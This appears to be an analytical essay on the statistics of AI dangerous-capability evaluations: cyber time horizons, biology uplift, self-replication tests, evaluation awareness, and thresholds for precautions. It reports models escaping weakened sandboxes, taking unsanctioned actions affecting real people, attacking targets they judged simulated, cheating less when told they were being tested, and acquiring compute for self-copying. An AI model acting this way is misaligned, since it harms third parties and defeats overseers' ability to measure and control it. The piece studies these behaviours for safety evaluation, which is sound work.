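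AISI fitted the 4.7-month trend to only a few models. Leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range shows that no single model determines the result, but it is narrower than a confidence interval. A method called the jackknife turns such leave-one-out estimates into a standard error:

SE² = (n − 1)/n × sum of squared deviations of the n estimates from their average

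If there were eight models (a number chosen for illustration), two estimates of 4.1 and 5.0 months would imply a standard error of at least 0.6 months, whatever the other six estimates were. The 95% interval would run from about 3.2 to 6.2 months, or wider. An interval of 3.2 to 6.2 excludes eight months, so the pace since late 2024 was probably faster than the average since 2023.

AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple agent program, which makes results comparable over time. The limit also understates what recent models can do, because they benefit more than older ones from extra tokens. But a fixed token limit doesn't keep results comparable if the agent program changes. In a separate experiment, AISI's best program reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens a basic one needed. Switching to the better program partway through a series would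 be like raising the token limit nearly eightfold.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its task suite was saturated. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. But a model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would solve all six about 5% of the time, so those six tasks alone cannot establish that Mythos Preview's success rate at that length is above 80%.

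AISI calculates that METR's software horizons at 80% success doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period. This supports the estimate for cyber tasks, but the two series include many of the same models, so they are not independent.

### Simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a simulated company. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally good, ten attempts each would still produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time.

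The results on AISI's hardest range are much clearer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as a network with stronger defences and no planted weakness. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' ability, not what an ordinary user could get them to do.

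Chance cannot explain that difference, but the difference doesn't show how fast cyber skill is growing. Twelve runs on one network all measure the same task, and a small improvement can sharply raise the success rate on a long attack. A model that must complete 32 steps finishes 19% of the time if it has a 95% chance of success at each step, and 72% of the time if it has a 99% chance. The ranges therefore show that newer models can do something their predecessors could not, but the time horizons are better evidence of the pace.

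### Biological assistance

AISI tests models on more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which PhD-level experts scored 38%. In 2022 models scored about 40% below the experts, and in 2025 the best scored about 60% above them. That is a rise from roughly 23% to 61% of the available marks, or about 13 points a year. The rise is about ten times its standard error if the questions are treated as independent, so analysts can be confident that models improved. They cannot tell from these figures alone whether the improvement sped up.

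Scores relative to experts are hard to compare between tests. A perfect model would score 163% higher than experts who score 38%, but only 56% higher than experts who score 64%, as they did on one of AISI's tests with laboratory images.

Answering questions is also different from helping a person do laboratory work. AISI asked non-experts to write plans for a virus experiment, and those who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the AI group would have. This is good evidence that the models helped, but showing a trend would require repeating the study with newer models and similar people.

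Anthropic has run the same exercise with successive models, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work without Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Two models are too few to establish a trend, particularly when the measure is the graders' guess and the teams may have differed in skill.

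### Autonomous replication

RepliBench is AISI's set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, such as buying computing power and keeping access to it. The trend uses 11 of them. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Skill on these tasks clearly rose, but each task counts for about 9 percentage points of the success rate, so a different set of 11 could show noticeably faster or slower progress. Better agent programs may also have contributed to the rise. On a software benchmark, AISI found that the best agent programs raised success rates by almost 40% in late 2024.

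A model must succeed at every stage to copy itself, so its average success rate across the stages can hide how close it is to doing so. AISI found that models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install a copy and keep it running. If a hypothetical model succeeded at four stages 90, 80, 40 and 30% of the time, its average would be 60%, but its chance of completing all four would be about 9%, assuming the stages are independent. If the two lowest rates doubled, the average would rise to 78% and the chance of completing all four would quadruple to about 35%. AISI also points out that its tasks are simpler than the real actions.

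The series support different claims:

| Series | Period | Observed change | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber time horizon | 2023 to early 2026 | Doubling time of 8 months, then 4.7 | Rise, and probably an acceleration |
| Zero Energy range | 2026 models | No successes, then success in every completed run | Rise between those models, but no pace |
| Biology questions | 2022 to 2025 | 40% below experts to 60% above | Rise |
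| Anthropic's biology exercise | Two models | 8.4 to 15 days of expert work | Neither |
| RepliBench | 2023 to mid-2025 | Under 5% to over 60% | Rise |

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

All of these tests measure capability, or what a model can do when someone asks it to and gives it suitable tools. They don't measure how likely a model is to do something harmful unasked, and that likelihood and capability can move in opposite directions. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier models at finding software flaws but less likely to leave its sandbox, the closed environment that limits what a model can reach.

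*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The drop from 39% is too large to be chance unless there were very few scenarios. The gap between 3.3% and 3.1% is not evidence of a real difference by itself. Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference that small.

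Mythos 5 had also misbehaved outside Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21% (95% interval about 11% to 35%). This rate can't be compared directly with the 39% because the tasks and the opportunities to misbehave were different.

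Changing how a behaviour is detected can distort its apparent trend, just as it distorts incident counts. AISI revised its automated cheating detector several times to reduce false positives, and describes the resulting counts as lower bounds. Running the latest detector on stored records of old tests would make the counts for old and new models comparable.

### How awareness of tests distorts a trend

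Models increasingly show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this and other obstacles to overseeing AI systems. In AISI's pre-release testing, a version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

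Anthropic uses a stricter measure than whether a model considers the possibility that it is being tested. An investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge decides whether awareness of a test shaped one of the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Its main criticism is that Anthropic says little about how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

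A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that it was part of a test of behaviour. The sentence reduced cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. In Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single artificial task.

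If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour is a mixture:

measured rate = a × rate when suspicious + (1 − a) × rate when not suspicious

Here a is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test. Suppose the rate is 7% when the model suspects a test and 34% when it doesn't. If a rises from 20% to 90%, the measured rate falls from 29% to 10%, even though the model would behave as before in real use.

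A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also hide a rise in misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of scenarios when suspicious and 20% when not, and is suspicious in 40% of test scenarios. The measured rate is 12.8%. Suppose its successor also misbehaves in 2% of scenarios when suspicious, but in 40% when not, and is suspicious in 80% of test scenarios. The measured rate falls to 9.6%, even though misbehaviour has doubled in real use, where neither model suspects a test.

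A model may also behave worse in a test if it believes nobody real is affected. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for that conclusion. If the model would have behaved better with targets it believed were real, the test overstates the danger. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

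According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because they were better trained or because they were more aware of being tested.

The sandbox figures do not show whether Mythos 5.2 broke out less often only because it suspected a test. Suppose it would still break out in 39% of scenarios when it did not suspect a test, and never when it did. It would then have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios for the measured rate to fall to 3.1%. At 43%, the level on Anthropic's stricter measure, the measured rate would be 22%, so that level of awareness is too low to explain the whole drop. The level AISI found would be enough. Both levels come from other tests, so the level in the sandbox scenarios could be different.

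Evaluators could learn more by running successive models on the same scenarios, varying how realistic each scenario looks, and reporting the difference in behaviour. They could also compare test results with records of actual use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

### The dispute over the burden of proof

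Capability tests can show that capabilities are rising and still leave doubt about whether a particular model is dangerous. The outcome then depends on what people assume until they have better evidence. In 2011, climate scientists argued about what to assume by default in their own field in the journal *WIREs Climate Change*.

Kevin Trenberth, a climate scientist, pointed out that attribution studies usually start from the null hypothesis that humans had no influence. Since the IPCC had already concluded that warming was unequivocal and very likely due mostly to human activity, he proposed reversing the null hypothesis. Scientists would assume a human influence on weather and climate events unless the evidence showed otherwise. The traditional approach guards against false alarms, but it misses many real effects when data are scarce.

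In *Nullifying the climate null hypothesis*, Judith Curry, another climate scientist, rejected the reversal and suggested giving up this kind of hypothesis test, because a yes-or-no test is poorly suited to asking how much humans and natural variation each contribute. Myles Allen, a physicist who studies attribution, defended the traditional null hypothesis against both proposals. Humans can influence the climate as a whole without making every flood or cold spell more likely. Allen argued that scientists can still usefully test whether human influence raised the risk of a particular event, and whether it more than doubled that risk.

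The same disagreement applies to AI tests. Suppose a model fails all six of the longest tasks in a suite. Under the traditional null hypothesis, evaluators have found no dangerous ability, but under the reversed one they have not ruled it out, because a model with a true success rate of 39% would also fail all six about 5% of the time. A weak test therefore favours the side without the burden of proof. Allen's objection also applies, since a rise in general cyber skill does not show that a given model can break into a well-defended network.

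In *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (2021), Elisabeth Lloyd, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared scientific standards of proof with those of civil courts, which usually require only that a claim is more likely than not. They concluded that scientists often demand more evidence than courts or policymakers need, and recommended that the IPCC use "more likely than not" more prominently. That standard makes sense for deciding which of two claims to believe, but even 50% can be too high a threshold for taking precautions, because missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

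### A rule for acting under uncertainty

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. If a company takes precautions and there was no danger, it pays the cost of a false alarm, F. If it does nothing and the danger was real, the cost of the missed danger is M. The expected cost of taking precautions is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Precautions are better when

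p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, so the company should act when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, precautions are better than waiting when the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Counting the harm of a false alarm as 1, the expected harm at a probability of 8% is 0.92 with precautions and 0.72 without, so waiting is better. At 15%, it is 0.85 with precautions and 1.35 without, so precautions are better.

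M must be the additional loss from failing to act, which depends on how well the precautions work. Suppose the harm would cause a loss of 10, and the precautions cause a loss of 1 whether or not they are needed. If the precautions prevent all of the harm, M is 10 − 1 = 9 and the threshold is 10%. If they prevent only half of it, M is 5 − 1 = 4 and the threshold rises to 20%.

The rule can recommend precautions even after a test finds nothing. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Their test has a power of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the result is not significant. The probability of danger falls to

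(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 12%

This is still above the 10% threshold. If the test had 90% power, the same negative result would reduce the probability to under 3%, and the company could reasonably go ahead.

### Objections to the rule

People may disagree about how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. A company bears much of the loss from a delayed release, while the public would bear most of the harm from a cyberattack. If one side thinks a missed danger is four times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is 19 times as bad, their thresholds for acting are 20% and 5%. Both would act at a probability of 30% and wait at 2%, but at 10% only the second would act. For extreme harms, a missed danger can be so much worse than a false alarm that almost any suspicion exceeds the threshold, and the rule then gives little practical guidance.

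Repeated false alarms may also lead governments to ignore warnings and companies to stop cooperating. If evaluators are well calibrated and act whenever the probability of danger reaches 10%, up to nine in ten of their warnings may turn out to be unnecessary. One answer is to count the loss of trust as part of F, the harm from a false alarm. If this doubles F while M, the harm from a missed danger, stays at nine, the threshold rises from 10% to 18%. But ignoring a series of small risks is also dangerous. If each of ten models independently has a 12% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is 72%.

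The rule also gives people an incentive to shape the evidence. A company that wants to release a model can test it with a small budget or a basic agent program. AISI raised a model's success rate on cyber tasks by nearly 10 points through two weeks of work on its agent program, so a company could get a more reassuring result by putting less effort into the test. People who favour restrictions have the opposite incentive, and can choose pessimistic assumptions or publicise only the most alarming tests. Choosing the tests and threshold in advance limits both problems, as does having outsiders repeat the tests.

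Thresholds without a number are easier to dispute or reinterpret. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the company's second threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but asks what result would have crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated AI research has a similar weakness because it relies partly on judging what is "plausible".

### Choosing a trigger for precautions

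A company or government has to turn these ideas into a trigger, which is the result that will make it act. Suppose, for illustration, that a cyber time horizon of 16 hours would be dangerous. The 95% interval for a measured horizon extends by a factor of two in either direction, and horizons double every 4.7 months. If the interval is read as a statement of probability, the possible triggers are:

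| Trigger | Measured horizon when precautions start | Timing relative to a measured 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% significance test shows that the horizon is above 16 hours | 32 hours | 4.7 months later |
| Danger is more likely than not | 16 hours | At the same time |
| Probability of danger reaches 10% | 10 hours | 3.1 months earlier |
| Reversed test can no longer show that the horizon is below 16 hours | 8 hours | 4.7 months earlier |
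| Safety margin of a factor of four | 4 hours | 9.4 months earlier |

Precautions would start almost eight months later under the significance test than under the 10% rule. With AISI's current suite they might never start, because its longest task takes 12 hours, which is too short to reliably establish a 32-hour horizon. A significance test is useful for deciding whether to report a trend, but the 5% standard doesn't account for how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

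A stated probability does allow for those consequences. It can also combine test results with other information, such as incidents and the abilities of similar models. But it depends on judgement, and outsiders can check it only if forecasters publish their numbers and how their earlier estimates turned out. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the recent incidents. The assessment gave no number, so readers can't tell whether the change crossed a threshold of 1% or 10%.

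Safety margins are simpler to apply because the company acts at a fixed measurement well below the dangerous level. In the example, the factor of four allows a factor of two for measurement error and another two for growth during the 4.7 months that precautions might take to put in place. If horizons doubled every three months instead, they would double about 1.6 times in that period. The margin would then have to be about a factor of six, and the company would start putting precautions in place at a measured horizon of 2.7 hours.

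A margin works best where a series has meaningful units and a known pace, as cyber time horizons do. In biology, there is no agreed exam score at which a model becomes dangerous, so any margin would be largely arbitrary. Margins suit sandbox behaviour even less, because if a model recognises most of the tests, the gap between a measured rate of 3.1% and one of 39% does not show how much safer it is in use.
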